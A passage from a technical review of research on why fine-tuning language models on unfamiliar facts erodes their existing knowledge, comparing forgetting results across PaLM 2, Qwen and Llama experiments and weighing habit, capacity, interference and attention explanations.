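| Natural mixture (about 36% Unknown) | 38.6% | 41.8% |
| Half Unknown | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Only Unknown | 28.6% | 25.8% |

The equation overestimates the damage for the two sets that contain Known examples and underestimates it for the one that doesn't. These errors suggest that the relationship is not linear, and that Unknown examples do disproportionate damage when the set has no Known ones. But there are only three cases, and the natural mixture also differs from the other sets in how its Known examples are divided among the SliCK grades.

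The regression is weaker evidence than the removal experiment because many of its data points come from successive epochs of the same runs. As training continues, a model fits more Unknown examples, but it also makes more updates, moves further from its original parameters and repeats the same training questions more often. If any of these other changes lowered accuracy, the regression could attribute the loss to the Unknown examples instead. Neighbouring epochs of a run also give similar results, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. Differences between the training sets help to separate these causes, but not completely.

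In the removal experiment, the researchers train two models on the same Known examples for the same number of epochs, but include Unknown examples for only one of them. Only that model loses much accuracy, which is good evidence that the Unknown examples cause the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has to learn the facts in those examples or whether training on them for many epochs would be enough.

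### Training on Unknown examples alone

The largest losses in the PaLM 2-S experiments occurred when the training set contained only Unknown examples. The table compares that model with the one trained on the natural mixture. Each cell lists accuracy at early stopping, then at convergence.

| Grade of the test question | Number of questions | Trained only on Unknown | Trained on the natural mixture |
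|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 2,464 | 95.6% → 55.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |
| MaybeKnown | 2,699 | 52.9% → 36.6% | 67.6% → 61.7% |
| WeaklyKnown | 1,856 | 6.5% → 12.2% | 14.1% → 14.8% |
| Unknown | 3,462 | 0.6% → 3.2% | 1.8% → 2.5% |
| All | 10,481 | 37.5% → 25.8% | 43.5% → 41.8% |

When fine-tuned on Unknown facts alone, the model answered nearly all of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping but got 44% of them wrong after 50 epochs. This loss occurred during the later epochs, when the model was fitting most of its training examples.

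The 11.7-point fall in overall accuracy slightly understates the forgetting. Multiplying each category's change in accuracy by its number of questions gives about 980 fewer correct answers to HighlyKnown questions and 440 fewer to MaybeKnown ones, a combined loss equal to 13.6% of the test set. About 200 additional correct answers to WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions partly offset this loss, possibly because further training made the model less likely to repeat its usual wrong answers and it occasionally gave a correct one instead.

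After training on the natural mixture, PaLM 2-S lost only 2.5 points on HighlyKnown questions and 5.9 on MaybeKnown ones, although more than a third of its training examples were Unknown and it learned them all. The damage was modest even after far more epochs than developers would normally use. Training on WeaklyKnown examples can also cause damage. A model trained only on these fell from 95.0% to 73.5% on HighlyKnown questions, which is consistent with it having to memorise most of its training examples.

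### Relations that were not in the training set

All these test questions use the same templates as the training questions. A model that has learned many new birthplaces might mix up birthplaces but still answer other kinds of questions as well as before. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues held back twelve relations from training, then discarded five that were too similar to the training relations (place of death, for instance, is close to place of birth). The remaining seven gave 5,848 test questions, such as who owns a company or who wrote a book.

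The Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on questions about the new relations, again mostly after the model had fitted them. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the trained relations. The regression for the new relations gave $\beta_0=36.2$, $\beta_{\text{kn}}=3.2$ and $\beta_{\text{unk}}=-3.0$, with $R^2=0.95$. For the half-Unknown training set, it predicts that accuracy falls by about 1.4 points between fitting a tenth of the Unknown examples and fitting all of them, compared with 3.7 points on the trained relations.

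Learning where places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. That is a reasonable guess, but the result does not establish it, because changes to stored facts about one relation could also affect facts about another. The effect is smaller on relations outside the training set, which shows that most of the damage is specific to the kinds of question the model was trained on.

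### The same experiment on newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models, using a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. Their held-out questions were all HighlyKnown, so a fall in accuracy directly measures forgetting.

The held-out accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked early at 93%, fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them all. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown examples out, held-out accuracy stayed stable throughout training and ended at 95.8%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the Unknown examples and at 95–97% without them.

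The loss of 15 points can't be compared directly with PaLM 2-S's loss of 4.2 points on its own half-Unknown training set, because the two numbers have different denominators. Only 49% of the questions in the PaLM 2-S test set are HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown. If the whole 4.2-point loss fell on those questions, it would be about 8.5 points when measured on them alone. The rest of the difference could come from the smaller model, the higher learning rate or the much larger number of updates per epoch.

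The models lost more of the knowledge they held less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, and the larger models lost 18 to 19 points. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model stores these facts less robustly, so smaller changes can make it miss them. Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on the natural mixture also harmed MaybeKnown facts more than HighlyKnown ones, but fine-tuning it on only Unknown examples harmed HighlyKnown facts more.

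Training on known facts alone reduced accuracy on at least one grade of question. The small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions started at 15–17% and was still about 14% after training on the mixture, but it fell to 4–5% after training only on HighlyKnown examples. Kaplan and colleagues speculate that training on easy facts makes a model worse at retrieving difficult ones.

#### Learning the facts versus training on them

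The removal experiments could not separate learning the Unknown facts from merely training on them for a long time. The models in which Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the parameters come closer to doing so, because they differed in how many of the Unknown facts they learned:

| Parameters trained | Unknown examples learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
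| Feed-forward layers, "down" matrices only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, "gate" and "up" matrices only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Every model in the table trained on Unknown examples, but those that learned few of them forgot little. This strongly supports the idea that learning the examples, rather than just training on them, causes the forgetting. It isn't conclusive, because a model with fewer trainable parameters may also change less overall, and forgetting could depend on the total amount of change.

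Kaplan and colleagues slightly overstate the relationship when they call it monotone across all the configurations they tried. Two models with only one part of the attention layers trained learned less than 1% of the Unknown examples but scored only 90.1% on held-out questions, below the "down" model in the table. Those two also did worst on the Known training examples (91–92%), so they may not have fully learned the question format.

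#### Facts that stay in the training set

The fully trained model that dropped to 78.0% on held-out questions still answered 99.0% of its Known training questions correctly. Repeated training on a known fact evidently protects that fact, but not all the other facts the model knows.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found the same difference in a small biomedical experiment. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and withheld another 400 terms. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for only 22 of the training terms and 21 of the withheld ones. Over 20 epochs, it was more likely to lose the identifiers it had known if they were withheld than if they were in the training set. The evidence is thin because it rests on 43 facts, and they counted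 a fact as lost if the model got it wrong after any epoch, even if it recovered later.

#### A test on ordinary instruction data

Because most fine-tuning data does not consist of isolated facts, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They used another model to find the factual claims in the examples and write test questions. Accuracy on held-out known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak across all runs. It ended only 2.6 points below its level before fine-tuning, falling from 82.0% to 79.5%, because early training had first improved the model's answers. When they trained only the attention layers on the same data, accuracy ended 0.9 points below the peak. That fits the explanation, but a comparison with Alpaca examples whose claims the model already knew would be more direct evidence.

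### When every fact of one kind is unfamiliar

Gekhman and colleagues drew the same percentage of Unknown examples from every relation, so their experiments can't show whether the distribution of unfamiliar facts across relations matters. For example, a training set could be 25% unfamiliar because a quarter of the facts in every relation are new, or because all the birthplaces are new and everything else is known.

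In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 3,000 fictional people to separate these cases. Each person has a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers first continued the pre-training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They used 1,000 of the 2,000 for known training examples and kept the rest for testing. The model had no information about the remaining 1,000 people in the dataset, who supplied the unknown examples.

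Dang and colleagues then trained a baseline model to answer questions about all four attributes of the known people. For each of four other models, they replaced the training questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people and left the other three attributes unchanged. They also tested the models on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions that they had graded HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown. The table gives the baseline's accuracy, then the accuracy of the model with the replaced attribute.

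| Attribute replaced | Test questions about that attribute | Average over the other three attributes | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | 53.7% → 52.0% | 19.9% → 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | 50.3% → 48.6% | 19.9% → 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% → 24.4% | 54.7% → 53.7% | 19.9% → 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | 57.3% → 55.7% | 19.9% → 14.3% |

Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by about 29 points on average, more than half of the baseline's accuracy. The other three attributes lost only one or two points, which Dang and colleagues attribute to the known examples of those attributes that remained in training. The EntityQuestions results are harder to interpret because the baseline itself correctly answered only 19.9% of the questions that the original model supposedly knew. Much of that knowledge had probably become inaccessible before the unknown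 examples were introduced.

#### KeepKnown and RemoveKnown

Next, Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of one attribute's facts. They kept that attribute's remaining known examples in the training set in the KeepKnown condition and deleted them in the RemoveKnown condition. With 1,000 questions per attribute and a replacement rate of 5%, both models train on 50 unknown majors, but only the KeepKnown model also trains on the 950 known majors.

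Accuracy in the KeepKnown condition declined gradually at first, then sharply once unknown facts dominated. In the RemoveKnown condition, accuracy was already very low at small replacement rates, even though the overall share of unfamiliar examples was almost the same (50 of 3,050, or 1.6%, compared with 50 of 4,000, or 1.3%, for KeepKnown). Dang and colleagues conclude that the degree of unfamiliarity within one kind of fact matters more than the overall share. The linear model's errors are consistent with this, since it underestimated the damage most when no relation had any Known examples.

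The two conditions have the same unknown examples and differ only in the known ones, so they show convincingly that known examples of the same kind make a large difference. It is less clear how much damage the 50 unknown examples do, because a model trained on no questions about majors might also answer them badly for lack of practice. However, accuracy on EntityQuestions also fell faster in the RemoveKnown condition, which a lack of practice with majors would not obviously explain. The overall share of unknown examples also matters, because accuracy in the KeepKnown condition kept falling as that share rose.

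#### Is this forgetting?

The timing of the accuracy loss is a reason to treat these results separately from those on PaLM 2-S. After one epoch, accuracy on the replaced attribute was already 52% lower than the baseline's in relative terms, and after 20 epochs it was 49% lower. Between those points, the share of unknown training examples the model could answer rose from about half after three epochs to over 95%. If learning new facts were the main cause, the accuracy loss should have grown too. In PaLM 2-S, the Unknown examples were neutral at first and harmful only later.

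The choice of baseline may explain part of this. Dang and colleagues compare each model's accuracy with that of a model fine-tuned on known facts about the same attribute, rather than with its own accuracy before fine-tuning. The fictional facts came from biographies, so the model may have needed fine-tuning on known facts to learn to answer questions from a biography. A model fine-tuned only on unknown people would then have missed this benefit without forgetting anything.

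The effect was smaller but still substantial for real facts, which the model had learned in its original pre-training. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four relations from EntityQuestions and 500 examples of each, accuracy fell by 37% relative to the baseline on the replaced relation and by 3% on the other three. With the fictional biographies, the relative loss on the replaced attribute was 50% for Llama 3.2 1B, 81% for Qwen3 8B and 74% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Larger models were also affected, although the two largest trained for only one epoch and at a lower learning rate.

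#### Spread to reasoning tasks

Dang and colleagues also wrote three reasoning tasks for each attribute, in which the model recalls a fact and then works something out from it. For majors, the model has to name the field of a person's major, say whether two people's majors are in the same field, or list every second letter of the major's name. They trained a model on all twelve tasks and the four kinds of direct question, then replaced the examples for one task at a time with examples about unknown people.

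Accuracy on the replaced task usually fell sharply. It dropped from 70.7% to 14.1% on the letters of a person's major, and from 67.7% to 9.1% on the tenth anniversary of a person's death. It fell less on tasks where guessing works fairly well, such as deciding which of two people died first (91.4% to 84.9%). Accuracy on each of the other reasoning tasks fell by no more than about 5 points, even when the task used the same attribute as the replaced one.

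Scores on direct questions fell more on average than scores on those other reasoning tasks, even though direct questions require no reasoning. Dang and colleagues relate this to shared wording, but the averages depend heavily on one set of questions. On direct questions about majors, the baseline scored 29.7%, while the twelve other models ranged from 15.7% to 35.5%. One of the lowest scores, 16.5%, came from a model whose unknown examples concerned birth years, and the highest came from one whose unknown examples concerned universities. Because the results vary this much, they are weak evidence of which tasks the damage reaches, though the collapse on the replaced task itself is much larger than this variation.

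## Why learning new facts damages old ones

There are four main explanations for why a model loses known facts as it learns new ones. It may learn to answer without using its knowledge, run out of room to store facts, overwrite old facts that resemble the new ones, or attend less to the name in the question. More than one could be true, but they predict different patterns of loss.

### What each explanation predicts

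The habit explanation extends Schulman's conjecture about guessing to facts the model knows. Fine-tuning rewards a specific answer to every question, including ones the model has no basis for answering, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues take this to predict that any set of unknown facts will cause about the same damage, whatever their subject. But a habit of guessing when knowledge is missing need not affect questions the model can answer, so the explanation accounts for forgetting only if the habit spreads to those questions too.

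New facts may displace old ones because a model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

Interference means that a parameter change made for one subject also changes the model's answers about subjects it represents similarly. For example, a model that learns about new towns should lose facts about other towns before it loses facts about chemical elements.

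The attention explanation concerns how the model processes the question. To answer where someone was born, the model has to carry information from the person's name to the position where it produces the answer. If training weakens this step, the model will still name a plausible town, but its answer will depend less on the person. The facts would still be in the parameters, and the model should first fail to recall the least firmly stored ones. Its answers to other questions with similar wording should also get worse.

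### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues tested the first three explanations by teaching the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which countries invented places were in. One kind of training set used city-like names, made by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena yield "Bergadena". The other used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both, each place was assigned a real country at random, with all countries about equally common, and every question had the form "Which country is X located in?" The two kinds of training set differed only in the names.

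The model learned all the new facts in every run and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million city-like names, but only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every size from a thousand facts to a million.

A shortage of storage cannot easily explain this difference, because in both cases the model had to store a country for each of a million names. A million such facts may also be well within its capacity. Specifying one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers take less than 8 million bits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although recognising the names takes more. Capacity could still matter for a much smaller model or a much larger set of facts.

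In another set of runs with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels. Whichever kind of answer the model learned, it lost 38 to 41 points when the new facts were about city-like place names and 4 points when they were about identifiers. The damage therefore does not depend on the old and new facts sharing the same countries as answers.

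#### Four degrees of similarity

Kaplan and colleagues added two kinds of name in between city-like names and identifiers by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens from random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of each kind of name and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability that a name belongs to a city. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

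| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Probability of "city" from the probe | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rises with each increase in similarity across the four conditions. Four is a small number, and random losses would fall in this exact order once in 24 times, but the researchers could measure similarity before training, so they did not have to infer it from the damage. The cosine ordering also held at nearly every layer and in two smaller repetitions. The probe was less dependable, since its results were erratic in the middle layers and its ordering held in only one of the two repetitions.

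#### Drift in the representations of known places

If similar names interfere, learning them might also change how the model represents real places. Kaplan and colleagues compared the hidden state in the middle of the network, at the last token of each held-out place name, before and after fine-tuning. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity of the two states, averaged over the held-out places.

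Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch for both identifiers and city-like names, while the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there for identifiers but rose to about 11% for city-like names as the model learned the new facts. Drift also stayed near 5% when the model learned city-like names under self-distillation, a method that limits changes in the model's predictions and prevents most of the forgetting.

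Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the representations of known places relative to one another. Their similarities to one another changed by about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.02 under self-distillation, and they became less similar to the representations of the invented places. So the model does not appear to confuse Milan with Bergadena by merging their representations. Learning to tell the new places apart seems to displace the representations of the old ones. The measurements don't establish that this drift causes the forgetting, since the same parameter changes could cause both.

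### Interference in an associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out why similar subjects might interfere, using the simplified model of fact storage that appeared earlier in connection with slow learning. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. A single matrix stores all the facts:

$$W=\sum_x u_{a(x)}k_x^\top,$$

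where $a(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the model computes a score $s_y(x)=u_y^\top Wk_x$ for every answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

Now fine-tune on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$. The loss is $-\log p_a$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of $y$ is $p_y-1$ for the correct answer and $p_y$ for any other. The derivative of the score with respect to $W$ is $u_yk_j^\top$. Multiplying the two and adding over all answers gives the gradient

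$$\sum_y p_y\,u_yk_j^\top-u_ak_j^\top=(\bar u-u_a)k_j^\top,$$

where $\bar u=\sum_y p_yu_y$ is the average output vector. Training moves against the gradient by a step of size $\eta$, so $\Delta W=\eta(u_a-\bar u)k_j^\top$.

The same change in $W$ alters the scores for every stored subject. For a known subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

$$\delta_y(h)=u_y^\top\Delta W\,k_h=\underbrace{\eta\,u_y^\top(u_a-\bar u)}_{\text{answer term}}\;\times\;\underbrace{k_j^\top k_h}_{\text{overlap of keys}}.$$

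The answer term is the same for all stored subjects, so the overlap determines how much each one changes. Subjects with perpendicular keys are unaffected.

In an invented example, a model chooses among three countries whose output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. It is learning that Bergadena is in Greece, but currently gives Italy a probability of 0.6 and Greece and Spain 0.2 each. With $\eta=0.5$, the answer terms are $0.5(1-0.2)=0.4$ for Greece, $0.5(0-0.6)=-0.3$ for Italy and $0.5(0-0.2)=-0.1$ for Spain. Suppose Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, while the key of an identifier with the same probabilities has an overlap of only 0.1 with Milan's.

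| Country | Score for Milan before | After learning about Bergadena | After learning about the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.97 |
| Greece | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| Spain | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

After one training step on Bergadena, the model places Milan in Greece, but after the same step on the identifier, it still places Milan in Italy. The step reduces Italy's initial lead of 0.4 by 0.7 times the overlap, so the model forgets the fact if the overlap is more than about 0.57. If Italy's lead had been 1, the model would still have placed Milan in Italy after the step on Bergadena.

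A real training set contains thousands of new facts that push Milan toward different countries, and many of these pushes cancel. Under some further assumptions, the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the summed squared overlaps, $S_h=\sum_j(k_j^\top k_h)^2$. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

$$P(\text{forget }h)\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the keys, and $g$ is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with old ones and the learning rate. It should be worse for facts with a small lead, which is a plausible reason why models lost more accuracy on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones.

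#### What the result assumes

The derivation treats fact storage as one matrix and each update as small. It holds the keys fixed during fine-tuning and assumes that output vectors point in random directions. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, and that none of them shares the stored fact's answer. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments violate these last two assumptions, because the countries repeat and include the answers to held-out questions. The final step approximates the combined disturbance by a normal distribution. For these reasons, they use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how many points a model will lose.

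The formula assumes that keys stay fixed, which fits poorly with the 11% drift in the hidden states that the researchers use as a stand-in for keys. The drift is evidence that known subjects are disturbed, but the formula describes a disturbance that would occur even if their keys never moved.

The formula also predicts one ordering incorrectly if the measured cosine similarities are used as the overlaps. For a million identifiers with a mean similarity of 0.45, the summed squared overlap averages at least $1{,}000{,}000\times0.45^2\approx202{,}500$. For 10,000 city-like names, it can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but the model lost 4 points with them and 10.3 with the city-like names.

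One possible reason is that much of the 0.45 comes from a component that all the representations share. Pushes through this component would affect all countries about equally and mostly cancel out. Only the similarity that remains without it would then matter, and for identifiers this could be close to zero. In that case the formula could still hold, but Kaplan and colleagues do not measure the remaining similarity.

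### Attention to the name in the question

An older explanation does not require any stored fact to change. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studied fine-tuning on facts that a model had seen in pre-training but stored poorly. The study began with a small simulated model that had seen every fact, some far more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on other questions than fine-tuning on the rarest, even though the model could recall all the facts in the form it had first seen them.

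They explained this with a one-layer model that reads two tokens, the subject $s$ and a question token $p_r$ for the relation (for example, "what is this person's occupation?"). Attention splits a total weight of 1 between the two. The subject token contributes what the model has stored about that person, and the question token contributes only what is typical of occupations in general.

In another invented example, the subject is a known physicist. The subject's name contributes a score of 3 to "physicist" and nothing to "actor", while the question token contributes 2 to "actor" and nothing to "physicist". If both weights are 0.5, "physicist" scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.0. If the weight on the subject falls to 0.3 and the weight on the question token rises to 0.7, "actor" scores higher, by 1.4 to 0.9, although the stored fact has not changed. For a better-known physicist whose name contributes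 6, the model would still answer correctly, by 1.8 to 1.4.

Fine-tuning moves attention toward whichever token is more useful for predicting the target. Let $\phi(t)$ be the vector for token $t$, $f$ the model's predicted distribution and $W_V$ the matrix that holds the stored associations. Then the usefulness of the two tokens is

$$s_{\text{rel}}=(\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(s),\qquad p_{\text{rel}}=(\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(p_r).$$

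If the model knows little about the subject, $s_{\text{rel}}$ tends to be smaller than $p_{\text{rel}}$, and the update shifts attention to the question token. All questions about occupations share this token, so the model then attends less to the name in each of them. Training on a well-stored fact has the opposite effect.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in real models with questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only the questions whose answer was the most common one for the relation (USA, soccer or actor) and split them into two halves, one about more popular subjects and one about less popular subjects. They fine-tuned on one half and tested on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Llama 7B also attended less to the subject after training on the obscure half. Accuracy on the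 most popular fifth of the test questions was about the same whichever half was used for training, but on less popular questions it was lower after training on the obscure half. This fits the prediction that poorly stored facts fail first.

Ignoring the name is an unusually effective shortcut in this experiment, because "actor" is the right answer to every occupation question in training. Most training sets have many different answers, so a model that ignored the name would get more of them wrong.

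#### Measurements after training on unknown people

In their experiments with fictional people, Dang and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen 2.5 1.5B attended to the tokens of a person's name as it produced the first token of the requested fact. They averaged this attention over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28 layers. As they replaced more of an attribute's known facts with unknown ones, attention to names and accuracy both fell. Both fell faster when they also removed the remaining known examples of that attribute.

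To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, the researchers added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before fine-tuning. The model then lost much less accuracy on the attribute with unknown facts and on the real questions from EntityQuestions. However, attention to names in the real questions fell further than without the penalty, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something else the penalty preserved.

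The reported fall in attention to names also depends on the comparison model, which was trained on known facts. When Dang and colleagues applied the same penalty while training only on known facts, attention to names ended 9.2% lower than after ordinary training on those facts. They conclude that training on known facts normally increases attention to names. Part of the reported fall may therefore be the absence of this increase rather than a loss caused by unknown facts. They also found that training on a small number of known facts at the end restores much of the lost accuracy, even for kinds of fact not included in that final training, which is hard to explain if the facts are no longer in the parameters.

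#### Similar wording and similar meaning

When attention shifts away from the name, it has to go to the other words in the question. Dang and colleagues therefore wrote variants of their twelve reasoning tasks to test whether damage spreads to questions with the same words or the same meaning. For example, one original question asks whether a person's birth year is odd. A variant with similar wording but a different meaning asks whether it is even. A variant with the same meaning but different wording asks whether the year of birth, "when considered as an integer", belongs to "the category of odd values".

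| Test question compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Accuracy lost because of unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording affects the damage much more than changing the meaning does. But the changes in meaning were often small, such as from odd to even or from "died first" to "died later", and the model still had to recall the same fact about the person. The experiment therefore shows that changing the wording limits the damage, but it provides less evidence about the effect of large changes in meaning.

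This result is consistent with that of Kaplan and colleagues, although they attribute forgetting to "semantic" overlap. In both experiments, the damage is greater when new and old questions share tokens. The shared tokens are in the name in one experiment and in the rest of the question in the other. The city-like names are made of pieces of real names, and "Bergadena" has no meaning apart from its resemblance to them.

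#### Evidence against a change in attention

Two results suggest that attention is not the main cause of forgetting when a model has learned the new facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw accuracy on previously learned people collapse while attention patterns hardly changed, and concluded that training on new people quickly corrupts the associations stored in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model forgot as much when they trained only its feed-forward layers as when they trained all of it. Frozen attention layers can still behave differently if their inputs change, but the forgetting did not require changes to their parameters.

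The timing of the losses suggests that both mechanisms are probably real and dominate at different stages, which would reconcile these results. A model that has memorised thousands of separate facts must be using the names, so attention should matter most before it has learned them. Dang and colleagues' models lost most of their accuracy in that early stage. At that stage, Gekhman and colleagues' model trained only on Unknown examples also already did worse on MaybeKnown questions than their model trained on the natural mixture. Interference should increase as the model stores the new facts, which is when known facts suffered in the Qwen experiments. The division is not clean, however, because Dang and colleagues report similar overall trends after 20 epochs, when the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts.

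### New answers in unrelated contexts

Counting lost facts does not show what the model says instead. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a single new text in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short passages, most of them false or strange, each containing one of twelve keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One passage associates joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one passage at a time, mixed into ordinary training data for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, and then gave it prompts that shared the passage's theme but were otherwise unrelated to it.

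A model trained on the vermilion passage also began to describe sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid c)}\right],$$

where $c$ ranges over the unrelated prompts. A score of 10 means that the keyword became, on average, ten times as likely. The effect was much weaker for prompts about another theme, such as jobs, but it did not disappear. Three presentations of a passage, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

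Priming was stronger when the keyword had been a more surprising continuation of its passage before training, and there was little priming when the model had given the keyword a probability above about 0.001. This held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. To test whether surprise causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 passages that caused the most priming, adding intermediate statements that made the keyword less surprising. The models still learned the passages, but median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Plain rewrites reduced priming less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

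The answer term in the associative-memory formula can't explain this by itself. With perpendicular output vectors, the first push toward the keyword is proportional to $1-p$, which is nearly the same for a keyword with probability 0.001 (0.999) as for one with probability 0.00001 (0.99999). A rarer keyword does need a larger total change before the model has learned the passage, and priming could be a side effect of that change. Priming and memorisation rose together over the first five updates in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes" them.

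Priming shows that an answer can spread to very different subjects. The feeling of joy has little in common with sand or polluted water, but the prompts about them all call for a colour. This is closer to a change in how the model completes a kind of sentence than to confusion between similar subjects, so such confusion cannot be the only way new facts cause errors.

### How strong is the case for interference?

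Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar subjects is a main cause of forgetting. This is the best-supported of the four explanations for questions about where places are, but it is less clear how far the conclusion extends beyond such questions.

#### Damage to other relations

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on Unknown examples also damages answers about relations outside the training set, though less than answers about the trained relations. Interference could explain this if subjects of the other relations overlap somewhat with the new subjects, but less than subjects of the trained relations do. None of these studies measured that overlap, and the synthetic-name experiments used only one relation. Unless researchers measure overlap before training, interference could explain almost any pattern of damage, because two subjects nearly always have something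 in common.

The fictional biographies suggest that the key represents more than the subject. Dang and colleagues drew everyone's names from the same lists, so unknown people resembled known ones equally, whichever attribute was unfamiliar. Yet unknown birth years damaged answers about birth years far more than answers about universities. For interference to explain this, the key would have to represent the person together with the attribute. The known examples of the other attributes that remained in training must also have protected answers about those attributes.

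A stricter test would check predictions about individual facts. According to the formula, the facts most at risk within a single run are those with a small lead and a high overlap with the new subjects. Kaplan and colleagues compared average losses between training sets, which supports the general idea but doesn't test this prediction.

#### Could the model treat identifiers as a separate class?

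The random identifiers all begin with "Loc_", so a model could easily learn to answer questions about names with this prefix from a memorised list while treating real places as before. It could even learn a habit of answering without knowledge but apply it only to these names. The small loss with identifiers would then be evidence against only the crude form of the habit explanation, in which the habit applies equally to all questions.

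The intermediate names do not show whether the damage depends on a name's similarity to real cities or on how easily the model can recognise it as artificial, because replacing tokens changes both. The probe's estimates of whether a name belongs to a city fall in the same order as the damage, but we would also expect this if a habit spreads according to how much a question looks like the training questions. The drift measurements have the same ambiguity, since learning a rule for a separate class of inputs would leave the representations of real cities mostly undisturbed.

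More varied names could help distinguish the explanations. If identifiers with many different formats and no common prefix still did almost no damage, it would be harder to argue that the model had learned one rule for all of them. Researchers could also add an obvious label to every city-like name. If forgetting then disappeared while the names' keys still overlapped with those of real cities, a separate class would be the better explanation.

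#### Known facts and unknown queries

The held-out questions in these synthetic-name experiments were all HighlyKnown, so they can't show how the model responds when it has never known the answer. The habit explanation could be wrong about forgetting but right about guesses on unknown queries. For example, a model that still answers that Milan is in Italy may have learned from the same training to name a country for any town it has never encountered.

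## How answers to unknown questions come to resemble unfamiliar training targets

Kang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples teaches a model a single guess that suits those examples as a group, and that the model gives this guess when asked a new unfamiliar question. If the examples had specific answers as targets, the model gives a specific answer, which is usually wrong, whereas if the targets were "I don't know", it replies "I don't know".

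### The best guess when unfamiliar examples look alike

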